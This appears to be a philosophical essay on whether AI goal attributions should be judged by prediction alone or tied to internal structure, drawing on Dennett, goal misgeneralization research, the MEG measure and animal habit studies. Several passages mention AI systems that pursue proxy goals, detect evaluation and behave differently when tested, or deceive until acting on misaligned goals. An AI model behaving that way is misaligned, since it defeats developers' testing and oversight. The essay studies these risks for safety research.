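# Predicting behavior in new conditions as a test between realism and instrumentalism about AI goals

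## Goals, the intentional stance and unfamiliar conditions

A goal attribution is a claim that a system has a certain goal, made to explain or predict what the system does. People make such claims about one another, animals, companies and machines, and philosophers, economists and psychologists have built theories around the practice. AI safety researchers now rely on it too, because knowing a system's goal helps them predict what it will do next. However, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents. A philosophical dispute about what makes a goal attribution good underlies this gap. Instrumentalists judge an attribution only by its predictions, while realists also require something inside the system that corresponds to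 the goal. The dispute matters in practice when a system meets conditions unlike those in which it has been observed.

Suppose an agent plays a video game in which it starts at the left of each level, jumps over gaps and enemies, and finishes when it touches a coin, which the designers have always put at the far right. Over ten thousand levels, the agent has reached the coin almost every time. One observer concludes that it wants the coin, another that it wants to go right. Both attributions predict this record equally well. More levels of the same kind would not help to choose between them, because evidence favors one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under that hypothesis. Now suppose someone moves the coin to a ledge near the start. An agent that wants the coin should turn aside to the ledge, while one that wants to go right should run past it.

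Both observers made a behavior-fitted attribution, meaning they chose it because it matched the behavior observed so far. Someone else might find the part of the agent's network that responds to coins and check whether the agent's moves depend on it. That would produce a structure-tied attribution, which rests on evidence about the system's internal workings. In principle, it could help predict, before anyone moved the coin, whether the agent would then go to the ledge or the right-hand wall.

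### Predicting from physics, from design and from reasons

The intentional stance is the strategy of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described it alongside two other strategies. Someone taking the physical stance applies the laws of physics to what a thing is made of and the forces acting on it. A cook does this in a small way when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Someone taking the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as its designer intended. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. The design stance also works for living bodies. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), anyone who knows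 what a circulatory system is for can predict that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill.

The intentional stance proceeds in steps:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose. Dennett's rule of thumb is to credit it with every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has put within reach.
3. Work out what it ought to desire, on the same basis.
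4. Reason from those beliefs and desires to what it ought to do, and predict that.

Perfect rationality is only the opening assumption, and the predictor lowers it as the case requires.

The second step, attributing beliefs, is easy for the coin agent. It sees the whole screen, so it ought to believe that the gaps and enemies are where the screen shows them. The third step, attributing desires, is harder. For humans, Dennett can rely on a familiar list of basic desires, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, but there is no such list for a trained agent. Its designers intended it to want the coin, but designers can fail to produce the desire they intend, and the agent's record fits the other goal equally well.

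The intentional stance makes prediction easier. A typical chess position allows a great many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering. Someone who treats a chess program as trying to win can discard the rest without reading its code. Dennett also saw that attributing beliefs and desires can be empty. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it won't move. But we already knew that, and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. The two attributions to the coin agent are more useful because they correctly predict where the agent will end up in each new level, even though the gaps and enemies are arranged differently.

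Each stance also fails under some conditions. Nobody can use an alarm clock's design to predict when it will ring once the clock is full of liquid helium, so Dennett advises going back to physics. Similarly, if the intentional stance failed, we would set beliefs and desires aside and study the mechanism. But this failure may be harder to notice than the clock's, because an agent in a subtly unfamiliar situation may still look purposeful.

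### Instrumentalism and realism about goals

Instrumentalists about goals hold that a goal attribution is good if it predicts behavior well, whatever is inside the system. Realists hold that a goal attribution is true only if an internal state or structure of the right kind helps produce the behavior. An instrumentalist who counts only observed behavior will say that "the agent wants the coin" and "the agent wants to go right" were equally good attributions for ten thousand levels. A realist will say that one of them may have been false from the start, or both, if the agent runs on reflexes and nothing in it functions as a goal.

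*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) offers one account of what "the right kind" means. Under its definition, a system plans toward internally represented goals if it consistently selects its behavior by predicting whether that behavior will lead to some favored set of outcomes. The paper's example is PlaNet, an agent with three learned components. One estimates the present state of the surroundings from past observations, one predicts how that state will change after a given action, and one estimates how much reward a state will bring. PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, scores the results and uses the scores to refine its plan. An investigator looking for PlaNet's goal would examine the reward component, and would find a goal there if that component had learned a robust representation of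 desirable outcomes. Other agents consist of a single network with no such labeled parts, and the paper leaves open how far those networks implicitly plan toward goals.

Philosophers have long had a similar debate about beliefs. *Mild realism, causation, and folk psychology* (1995) argues against a strong form of realism, in which beliefs are internal states that cause actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between hard and soft instrumentalism. Hard instrumentalists deny that beliefs exist but still talk about them because it is useful. Soft instrumentalists hold that beliefs are real in the way the equator is real. No red stripe runs through the Congo, but it is still true that some countries lie on the equator.

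Dennett's view lies between crude versions of realism and instrumentalism. Under crude realism, having a belief is a plain fact about a person's insides, like having a virus, while under crude instrumentalism it is like having style or talent, where the answer depends on the interests of whoever asks. Dennett holds that belief is an objective phenomenon, but that an observer can discern it only by adopting the intentional stance and can confirm it only by the success of the resulting predictions. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, calls this position "mild realism". The philosopher Stephen Stich, in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*, reports that Dennett had earlier called it "instrumentalism" and came to think this a tactical error.

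Writers on AI still draw opposite conclusions from Dennett. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the intentional stance as a pragmatic strategy with no metaphysical implications. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that, by Dennett's criterion, the usefulness of ascribing agency to AI systems is at least good evidence that they really are intentional agents.

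### Training and two kinds of failure

Many of these agents learn by reinforcement learning. The designers choose a reward, a number that scores each step according to the situation, the action taken and the situation that follows. In the coin game, touching the coin might earn 10 points and everything else nothing. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. In current systems, this rule is a neural network with many adjustable parameters. During training, a program runs the agent through many episodes and adjusts the parameters to make actions that led to reward more likely.

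The training distribution is the range of situations the agent encountered during training and how often each occurred. Inputs or conditions that differ systematically from those in training are out of distribution, and the change from training conditions to these is a distribution shift. A level with a new layout is still from the training distribution if the coin is at the far right, as it was in training, but a level with the coin near the start is out of distribution.

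Good performance in training does not determine how a network will behave in new conditions. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two settings of a network's parameters that both score well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Which one emerges depends partly on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values, and also on the network's inductive biases, meaning the kinds of solution it tends to learn in preference to others. This can happen even when the reward contains no mistake. In the coin game, the designers rewarded exactly what they wanted, and they may still have produced an agent that moves to the right instead of toward the coin.

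Going right would then be a proxy goal, which coincides with the intended goal in training but can diverge from it elsewhere. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a real game that closely resembles the invented one. They expect proxies to be easier to learn than intended goals, because a proxy may depend on simpler features of the scene or bring more frequent feedback. They compare this to human beings, whom evolution selected for leaving descendants but who tend to care more about food and love.

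In goal misgeneralization, a trained system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The coin agent would show this if it cleared every gap and enemy but went past the coin. In a capability failure, the system acts incompetently, and no goal describes what it does. The agent might fall into the first gap or get stuck against a wall.

Langosco and colleagues make the contrast precise with probabilities. Let τ stand for a trajectory, the record of situations and actions in one run. They compare two families of explanation for it. One family consists of agents, each of which pursues some reward function R. The other consists of devices, policies d that nobody has optimized for any reward. Each R and each d receives a prior weight w, and the probability of the trajectory under each family is a weighted sum:

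A(τ) = Σ P(τ | R) · w(R), over all reward functions R

D(τ) = Σ P(τ | d) · w(d), over all devices d

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment while A(τ) is greater than D(τ) on average over its trajectories there. This means that it does badly by the designers' standard, but its behavior looks more like pursuing a goal than following an aimless rule. Bayes' rule then yields a probability for each reward function given the trajectory. The system's behavioral objective is the goal it appears to pursue, inferred in this way from its behavior alone.

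Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they provisionally take to mean that a small amount of tuning would make it perform the task well. If a small amount of tuning could not get the coin agent onto the ledge, its run past the coin would count as a capability failure. Following the intentional stance, they consider behavior consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well. They state explicitly that this requires neither an internal representation of the goal nor a desire to pursue it.

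An instrumentalist can therefore accept everything said so far about goal misgeneralization, since both definitions apply to behavior. But they apply only once the agent has acted in the new conditions, so an observer who has seen only the old levels can't use them to tell which goal the agent will turn out to have.

### Why safety depends on unfamiliar conditions

Langosco and colleagues think goal misgeneralization may be the more dangerous of the two failures, because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents. This contrast is somewhat overstated, since an accident at a chemical plant, for example, can be very bad. But competence does affect whether a remedy helps. As Ngo and colleagues point out, giving a planning agent a more accurate model of how the world changes would normally reduce its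 mistakes. If the agent's estimate of reward is systematically biased, however, the same improvement can make it better at reaching the wrong outcome.

In a video game, someone can find out how an AI system will behave by moving the coin and watching. The situations that matter most for safety often can't be tested this way. A company can't give an AI system real control of a payment network to find out whether the system would abuse it, because if it did, the test would cause the harm it was meant to prevent. *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers need AI systems to reject catastrophically dangerous options, but they can't safely test for that behavior directly.

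Testers can imitate a dangerous situation, but any systematic difference between the imitation and the real thing is itself a distribution shift. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can now tell whether they are being evaluated or have been deployed for real use, and can change their behavior accordingly. Arghal and colleagues also raise the possibility that a system with misaligned internal goals might behave well for as long as doing so served those goals. Such a system could do well in testing and still behave very differently afterwards.

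So developers must predict some of the most important behavior before anyone has seen it, and they usually do this by attributing goals to the AI. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, hold that predicting complex agents depends on attributing goals to them, although they criticize how researchers do it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, explain why goal attributions help: if an agent behaves as if it has a certain goal, observers can form reasonable expectations about what it will do in novel situations, including some where comprehensive safety testing is impossible. They then ask how reliable those expectations are. The coin agent behaved as if it had either of two goals, and these led to different predictions once the coin moved. A realist will want to look inside the agent before the coin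 moves, but an instrumentalist can do the same and treat the findings as another aid to prediction. This leaves open whether the need to predict behavior in new conditions commits us to realism about goals.

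## The case for judging goal attributions by prediction alone

An instrumentalist can accept that AI systems have goals. In *True Believers*, Dennett argues that having beliefs and desires is simply being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. To believe that there is milk in the fridge is to be a system whose behavior is best predicted by an interpretation that includes that belief. Likewise, the coin agent wants the coin if the interpretation that best predicts its behavior includes that desire, and an investigator would not need to find anything resembling a desire in its network.

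There must also be many predictions. Dennett (1994) says in *Get Real* that no single success counts for much, since anyone can correctly predict that a lectern will stay put. An observer can keep making new predictions about people indefinitely, and most of these predictions do far better than chance.

### What the intentional stance captures

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to this account. Suppose Martians know enough physics to predict every human movement from the motion of particles. They would have no use for beliefs and desires, so it may seem that people have these only from the point of view of less able observers. Dennett replies that the Martians might predict the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker dials a number to order 500 shares of General Motors. But if they saw only particles, they would not know that countless other movements, made by countless other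 people, would have had the same effect on the market.

The statement that the broker wants to buy 500 shares therefore summarizes some movements and also supports counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if things had been different. For example, it implies that the broker would have looked for another phone if the line had been dead. Observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it would succeed is an objective matter.

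The intentional stance can work even in an unprecedented situation. Dennett imagines a US secretary of state announcing that he is a paid agent of the KGB. Almost anyone can predict that the president will consult the cabinet and dismiss the secretary, and that newspapers will print editorials about it. We could not in practice derive these predictions from physics or biology. However, we can make them only because we already know a great deal about what presidents and journalists want, and we know much less about a trained network's goals.

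A realist may object that beliefs and desires cause nothing on this account, since they seem to be only a convenient description of behavior. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett answers that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this sort has found a causal power, which an experimenter can test by changing one thing at a time. His example is a restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch". It will attract a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its color will matter less than changing what passers-by take it to mean. Moving the coin while leaving the right-hand wall in place is the same kind of experiment.

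Dennett thought that the inside of a system matters. A thermostat is so simple that it could be connected to other devices and regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Suppose engineers gave it eyes to spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel. It would need far more internal machinery, and it would work properly in far fewer places. So a system whose behavior we can predict well from the intentional stance across many circumstances must have a complicated interior. Many philosophers go further and say that each belief corresponds to a separate brain state, built from parts as a sentence is built from words. Dennett expected some loose version of this theory to prove correct, but he treated it as a separate hypothesis, which someone could reject while still accepting that the pattern in people's behavior is real.

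An example in *Get Real* shows which internal differences matter to Dennett. Tweedledum recognizes faces by checking off their features, while Tweedledee judges the face as a whole. If an experiment revealed a face that only one of them could recognize, they would come to hold different beliefs. But if the two methods gave the same results under all experimental conditions, and not just in everyday life, Dennett would regard the difference as physiological, too fine to count as psychology.

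### The exchange between Shimi and Ngo

Adam Shimi, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar argument about goal-directedness. Researchers want to know whether an AI system is goal-directed largely because they want to know how safe it will be and how well it will compete with other systems. Both depend on what the system does. Two systems that would do the same thing in every possible situation would therefore be equally safe and equally competitive, even if one reasons about each case and the other looks up its action in an enormous table. Shimi concluded that they must also be equally goal-directed, because otherwise goal-directedness would vary while the things it was meant to predict stayed the same. On this view, a system's internals help us work out what it would do, but they aren't part of what it means to have goals.

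Richard Ngo, who co-wrote *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, replied that a property can help predict behavior without fully determining it. Knowing that people are angry helps us predict whether they will throw a punch, but of two equally angry people, one may be tired and go to bed instead of starting a fight. By the same reasoning, an angry person and a calm one may both go to bed without being equally angry. Ngo also thought that a behavioral definition would miss much of what anger is, because angry people often imagine hitting someone and people can pretend to be angry.

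Shimi conceded that the original argument probably failed, but kept its conclusion. If someone would act in exactly the same way in all situations and at all times whether really angry or only pretending, knowing which is true does not help predict whether they will throw a punch. An angry person and a calm one who both go to bed do not meet this condition, because they might act very differently after a good night's sleep.

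This answer succeeds for prediction, but it does not show that anger is only a pattern of behavior. Shimi allowed that we may care about some things, such as a person's well-being, for reasons other than their effect on behavior. But Shimi thought goal-directedness mattered because of its consequences for safety and competitiveness.

Ngo also doubted that the imagined case tells us much. Ngo could not see how anyone would build two generally intelligent systems that always acted alike but thought in fundamentally different ways, except with an infinite lookup table. Dennett makes the related argument that a giant table of clever answers could exist in our world only because some intelligent agent had worked the answers out beforehand. He gives the example of the playwright Oscar Wilde. If Wilde had lain awake composing replies to every remark he might hear and later recited them from memory,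 they would still have been his own witticisms.

Ngo also gives a more realistic example, AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It searches through many possible continuations of a game and uses a neural network to evaluate positions. The network can also play very well without search, so an observer might struggle to tell the full program from the network alone by watching their games. But knowing which one searches would help the observer predict their moves in positions that nobody had seen them play.

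This is a good reason to look inside a system, but it doesn't refute Shimi, because if the two players would choose different moves in some position, they don't act alike in every situation. *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi's restatement of the view about a year later, rejects behaviorism, the doctrine that we should explain behavior without attributing any mental states. It also holds that checking whether a system is goal-directed probably requires knowing its structure, since there may be no other practical way to find out what it will do. Shimi adds that training data, the learning algorithm and its inductive biases can be evidence too. By then, the two researchers would recommend much the same investigations. They still disagree about whether the internal facts these would uncover are part of having a goal.

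### Why a good attribution must hold in new conditions

Dennett's twins and Shimi's two systems have to match in unfamiliar conditions as well as familiar ones, so the view is much stricter than a weak instrumentalism on which goal attributions only have to fit observed behavior.

The weak version is easy to refute. It gives no grounds for choosing between the coin agent's two possible goals, although at least one of them will lead to a wrong prediction once the coin moves. Every record of behavior also fits some goal. We could say that the agent wanted to make exactly the moves it has made, in that order. This goal would fit perfectly but would not help us predict the agent's moves in the next level.

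A strong instrumentalist judges an attribution by how well it predicts what the system would do in every situation it could meet. The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen similarly expects scientific theories to be right about everything observable, including what nobody has observed. By this standard, if the coin agent would have run past a coin on the ledge, "it wants the coin" was the worse attribution even before anyone moved the coin. So a strong instrumentalist can agree with a realist that observers may be wrong about an agent's goal even while making ten thousand successful predictions. They would still disagree about why the observers were wrong, because the instrumentalist explains the mistake by what the agent would have done rather than by what was inside it.

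But there may not always be a single best attribution. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman, Ella, somewhat differently. Both predict her behavior well over the years, and both expect to be wrong sometimes. Then Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can treat the failure as one of the expected errors, just as Brown did after wrongly predicting whether she would order the steak or the lobster. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact that makes either interpretation the true one.

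Jones's excuse would not help someone who kept betting that the coin agent would turn aside for the coin. If the agent ran past the coin in level after level, the errors would be systematic and the bets would keep losing. But Ella's case shows a problem with judging attributions by their overall success, because an attribution can predict very well on average and still fail in the case that matters most.

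### Turning the idea into a measurement

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned Dennett's criterion into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. The goal is a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is.

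Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. The cheese is equally likely to be on the mouse's left or right. The mouse sees where the cheese is and then moves left or right. The utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it does not.

To calculate MEG, we first need to know what behavior to expect from a mouse that pursues cheese. We shouldn't assume that it always succeeds, because an agent can pursue a goal imperfectly. So for every average utility that a mouse could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in all other respects. The standard measure of randomness is entropy, and maximizing it avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its level of success. For a single decision, these policies all have the same form:

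q(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

Here q(d | s) is the probability of making move d in situation s, E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of that move, and the sum is over all available moves d′. The parameter β measures how consistently the mouse pursues the cheese. If β is zero, the mouse moves at random, and as β increases, it chooses the better move more reliably.

We then look for the policy of this kind that best predicts the mouse's actual policy, π:

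MEG(π) = max E[ Σ ( log q(D | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

The maximum is over the policies q from the previous step. The sum runs over the system's decisions D, and n is the number of options at each one. The average E is over the situations and decisions that arise when the system follows π. The first logarithm increases with the probability that q gives the actual decision, and the second is the score for guessing at random. Both logarithms are natural.

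Suppose the mouse moves toward the cheese 80% of the time. The formula for q gives this same probability when β = log 2, or about 0.69, and no other value of β predicts the mouse better. For a mouse that always moves toward the cheese, the best prediction comes from letting β grow without limit, so that q approaches certainty. The two results are:

80% reliable: (0.8 · log 0.8 + 0.2 · log 0.2) − log 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

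100% reliable: log 1 − log 0.5 ≈ 0 + 0.69 = 0.69

A mouse that ignored the cheese and moved at random would score 0. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. Ten choices by the perfectly reliable mouse are 1,024 times as probable under a policy of always pursuing cheese as under random movement. If the other mouse goes toward the cheese in eight of ten choices, the corresponding ratio is only about 7.

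Doubling all the utilities does not change MEG, which is desirable because the units of utility are arbitrary. A system scores zero for any goal whose achievement it cannot affect. More surprisingly, a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behavior would be just as hard to attribute to accident, although we would hardly say it was pursuing cheese. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases, but they leave it out for simplicity.

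When the goal is unknown, a computer can search a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behavior. If the class included utility functions over the system's own actions, any system that always acted the same way in the same situation could get the highest possible score, because it could be described as wanting to do whatever it did. Such an attribution is empty because it fits any record of behavior, so the researchers let the user restrict the class to other variables, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese.

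MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated four-by-ten grid, where an agent must reach a goal while avoiding a cliff and a wind sometimes pushes it off course. The more often the agent acted at random, the lower it scored. In another experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and scored an agent that behaved optimally. Its score for the goal they had set fell as the goal became easier to reach, because success was weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. But when the program searched for the best-fitting goal, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal consisting of only those squares predicted its behavior better than the goal the experimenters had set. The goal that best fits an agent's behavior can therefore differ from the intended goal even when the agent does exactly what its designers rewarded.

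### What prediction alone can and cannot supply

A behavioral standard has practical advantages. It applies to a system whose internals are secret or too complicated to understand, and it can be used to compare systems built in entirely different ways. An investigator could calculate MEG for an animal, a neural network or a conventional program without deciding what would count as a goal inside each of them. MEG also comes in degrees, so nobody has to draw a sharp line between systems that have goals and systems that don't. Finally, observers who disagree about an attribution can test it by comparing how well they predict the system's behavior.

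MEG also has practical limits. MacDermott and colleagues point out that it can't be calculated from recordings of behavior alone, because the program must also be able to try out other policies in the same environment. The calculation may be infeasible for large systems. The result also depends on which variables the investigator includes, so a low score may only mean that the investigator overlooked the system's real goal. Later objections concern how finely behavior can distinguish between goals.

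MEG measures prediction only over the situations a system actually encounters, which is its most important limitation for safety. Suppose a lamp always stands beside the cheese, and the mouse always goes to that side. The mouse scores 0.69 both for pursuing cheese and for pursuing the lamp. If an experimenter then places the lamp at random, regardless of where the cheese is, and the mouse follows the lamp, it will find the cheese only half the time. Its score for cheese will fall to 0, while its score for the lamp will stay at 0.69. Because the original two scores were equal, they could not have been used to predict this difference.

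MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experiments which change a system's circumstances might separate true goals from spurious ones. They call goals "true" if they still predict behavior well when the distribution shifts. This is a strong instrumentalist's standard, and more data from the same distribution cannot show that a goal meets it, because nobody observes all the situations a system could encounter.

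Deception makes it harder to test goal attributions by prediction. A reader of Shimi's restatement objected that a goal-directed system could behave in almost any way for a time in order to deceive. Shimi replied that the system must eventually pursue its goal to achieve it. This is reasonable as a claim about what having a goal involves, but a developer needs to know the goal before the system acts on it.

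Dennett says the intentional stance works on humans because evolution has shaped us to believe and want roughly what we ought to. Training also shapes an AI system, but in the coin game it rewarded going right as much as going to the coin. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that if researchers could reverse engineer the algorithms a network has learned, they might identify its goals in a way that holds up when conditions change, but in 2024 they judged behavioral methods more practical for the time being. A strong instrumentalist can welcome reverse-engineering research, but still has to explain why a network's internals should predict its behavior in new situations better than its past behavior does.

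## The case for tying goals to internal structure

A realist can answer that a network takes its internals with it into new conditions. If the coin agent chooses its moves by working out which of them lead to the coin, the parts that do this will still be there when someone moves the coin to the ledge. The pattern that observers noticed in its record, that it always finishes at the far right, may not survive the change. This suggests an argument that realism about goals is a practical necessity:

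1. Goal attributions that fit a system's past behavior equally well can disagree about what it will do in new conditions.
2. Evidence about the system's internal structure can show in advance which of them will hold.
3. Anyone who relies on such evidence is treating goals as real internal states.

If all three premises are true, anyone who needs to predict how AI systems will behave in new conditions has to be a realist about those systems' goals, whatever their stated philosophical view.

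Like the coin game, the freshwater plankton discussed in Okasha's *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022) illustrate the first premise. They change their depth over the course of the day, which keeps the light around them roughly constant. In a lake, light varies with other things that matter to plankton, such as the risk of being eaten. One observer could therefore say that the plankton are trying to stay in constant light and another that they are trying to avoid predators, and both would predict the daily movements correctly. With artificial lamps, an experimenter can change the light without changing the risk, and the two observers' predictions then differ. According to Okasha, the plankton respond mainly to light, although the behavior probably evolved because of some other benefit that comes with staying in constant light.

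Okasha concludes that behavior leaves the goal of a process badly underdetermined. Considering what an animal would do in hypothetical situations may help, but Okasha thinks it is better to appeal directly to something inside the animal. The most promising candidate is an inner representation of the goal that helps cause the behavior. Such a representation would also explain how a salmon can be heading for a home stream that has dried up, a difficult case for accounts that define a goal by where a process ends.

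The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected to an earlier theory of this kind on the grounds that we judge behavior to be goal-directed without ever observing an animal's inner workings. Okasha replies that Nagel confused what makes a process goal-directed with how we find out that it is. The reply is fair, but someone who needs a prediction still has to find out whether a process is goal-directed, so the second premise must be true of evidence that people can get.

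### Why past predictability may not last

*Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), an essay for AI safety researchers, defended Dennett's account and concluded that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent.

Rohin Shah, lead author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, mostly agreed but thought that the essay understated a problem. People who warn that AI could cause human extinction are predicting that a system will do something no system has done before. They usually explain this by saying that the system will be pursuing the wrong goal. But if having a goal only means being reliably predictable from the intentional stance, they still need to explain why the system should be predictable in that way. Our predictions may have succeeded in every situation so far, but none of those situations involved human extinction. Shah saw no reason in that success alone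 to expect the predictions to keep succeeding when the predicted outcome is a catastrophe.

jbkjr, who wrote the essay, replied that we need not limit the intentional stance to situations we have already seen. We can require an attribution to keep predicting well out of distribution, and then ask what about the system would make its predictions hold up there. We would want such an attribution to match the causes of the system's behavior as closely as possible, which requires assumptions about the system's architecture and inductive biases. But jbkjr thought these assumptions explain why an attribution generalizes, and do not replace the intentional stance as an account of what we mean by an agent. Shah agreed with all of this.

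Their agreement gives the second premise only partial support. Shah listed several things that could justify a prediction about new situations, including details of how a system works, extrapolation from empirical trends and analysis of a training method's inductive biases. Only the first requires looking inside the system. Someone might correctly predict that the coin agent will run past the ledge just by knowing how a hundred similarly trained agents behaved. So a realist has to show that a system's past behavior is not enough to predict what it will do, and also that internal evidence adds something to what we could learn from its training and from similar systems.

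The exchange also shows that someone can accept the first two premises without the third. For jbkjr, a good attribution should match the real causes of behavior, which is close to what a realist demands. But jbkjr wants this match because it improves prediction, and still denies any further fact about whether the system is really an agent.

### Block's machine

The American philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), gave a famous argument that internal processes matter even when behavior is perfect. His target was the idea that a system is intelligent if it is able to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might type to it. Block imagined a machine that works as follows:

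1. Before the conversation, a large team of programmers lists every exchange that someone could type in an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words. To make the replies convincing, the programmers write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
2. An interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the exchanges on its list that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
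3. The interrogator types another sentence, C. The machine finds the exchanges that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues in this way until the hour is over.

This machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is only copying each one's moves against the other.

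Block was writing about intelligence, but his example also applies to goals. Suppose Aunt Bertha wants her nephew to visit more often, and the programmers wrote her replies accordingly. The machine would keep returning to the subject of visits and would have an answer to every excuse. We could predict its replies well by attributing Aunt Bertha's desire to it. But it only matches one string of sentences to another. It does not represent the nephew or compare replies by how likely they are to bring him to the house, so a realist would say that it does not want him to visit.

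A realist can still accept that systems built unlike humans can have goals. Block imagines Martians who behave as we do but whose minds work on different principles, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He claims only that at least one way of producing intelligent-looking behavior, looking up answers that others have worked out, does not count as intelligence.

Block argues that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what the concept of intelligence means. He is responding to the objection that there are too many possible conversations for anyone to build it. He considers an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible strings, far more than the number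 of particles in the universe.

That reply succeeds against his target, but it makes the example less useful for questions about prediction. The programmers have anticipated everything an interrogator could type during the hour, so the machine never receives a new input. Predictions based on Aunt Bertha's desires will therefore never fail in that time, and Shimi's point about systems that always act alike applies here too. Block's machine may show that having a goal takes more than the right behavior, but not that ignoring this would lead anyone to a mistaken prediction.

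We learn more about prediction from Block's machine when we consider its limits. Block accepts that it would know nothing of events after the programmers finished, and suggests that it could imitate an intelligent castaway who has missed the news. He also accepts that it can only handle conversations up to some maximum length, but points out that people eventually die too. These replies are good defenses of his claim about the concept of intelligence. But someone who had only read the transcripts would expect Aunt Bertha to carry on in the sixty-first minute, whereas someone who knew how the machine worked would expect it to run out of replies.

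Any table that engineers could build would reach its limits much sooner. A table for the coin game might store the right moves for each of the ten thousand training levels and nothing else. It would do as well in those levels as an agent that works out its route, but it would fail on the first new layout.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (2021) gives the example of two programs that solve mazes, one by systematic search and the other by good rules of thumb. A commenter objected that the programs would behave alike only in the environments that someone had considered. For example, a program that always keeps to the wall on its right will find the exit of any maze whose walls are all connected. If the exit is in the middle, behind walls that do not connect to the outer ones, the program may circle forever. A program that records which passages it has tried will still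 reach the exit. An investigator who discovered that a maze-solver kept no such record could predict its failure before anyone built the new maze. The second premise needs cases of this kind, although this one concerns competence rather than goals, since both programs would be trying to reach the exit.

### Actions and habits in animals

Psychologists have long had to distinguish between explanations that fit the same behavior. When a hungry rat presses a lever that delivers food, it may want the food and have learned that pressing produces it. Or, after enough repetition, the sight of the lever may simply trigger pressing. Both explanations predict that the rat will press, but they make different predictions about what it will do once it no longer wants that food. Psychologists compare these predictions in a test called outcome devaluation.

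Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported an early version in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then made one group averse to the pellets by injecting the rats with lithium chloride, which causes illness, after they had eaten some. A control group also received pellets and injections, but at separate times. After several rounds, the first group ate fewer pellets than the controls. Finally, Adams and Dickinson let all the rats press the lever again but delivered no pellets.

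Withholding the pellets was essential because rats that still received them could have learned from the taste that pressing now led to something unpleasant. Without pellets, the rats could adjust only by combining two things they had learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are bad. The rats that had been ill did press less than the controls, as we would expect if they had been pressing because they wanted the pellets.

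Practice can change this result. In an experiment published in 1982, Adams gave some rats 100 rewarded presses and others 500 before making the pellets aversive. The rats with less training cut back their pressing, but the overtrained rats pressed about as much as their controls, even though they no longer wanted the food. Nothing in the training would have suggested this to an observer, and the rats that had pressed 500 times might even have seemed keener on the pellets.

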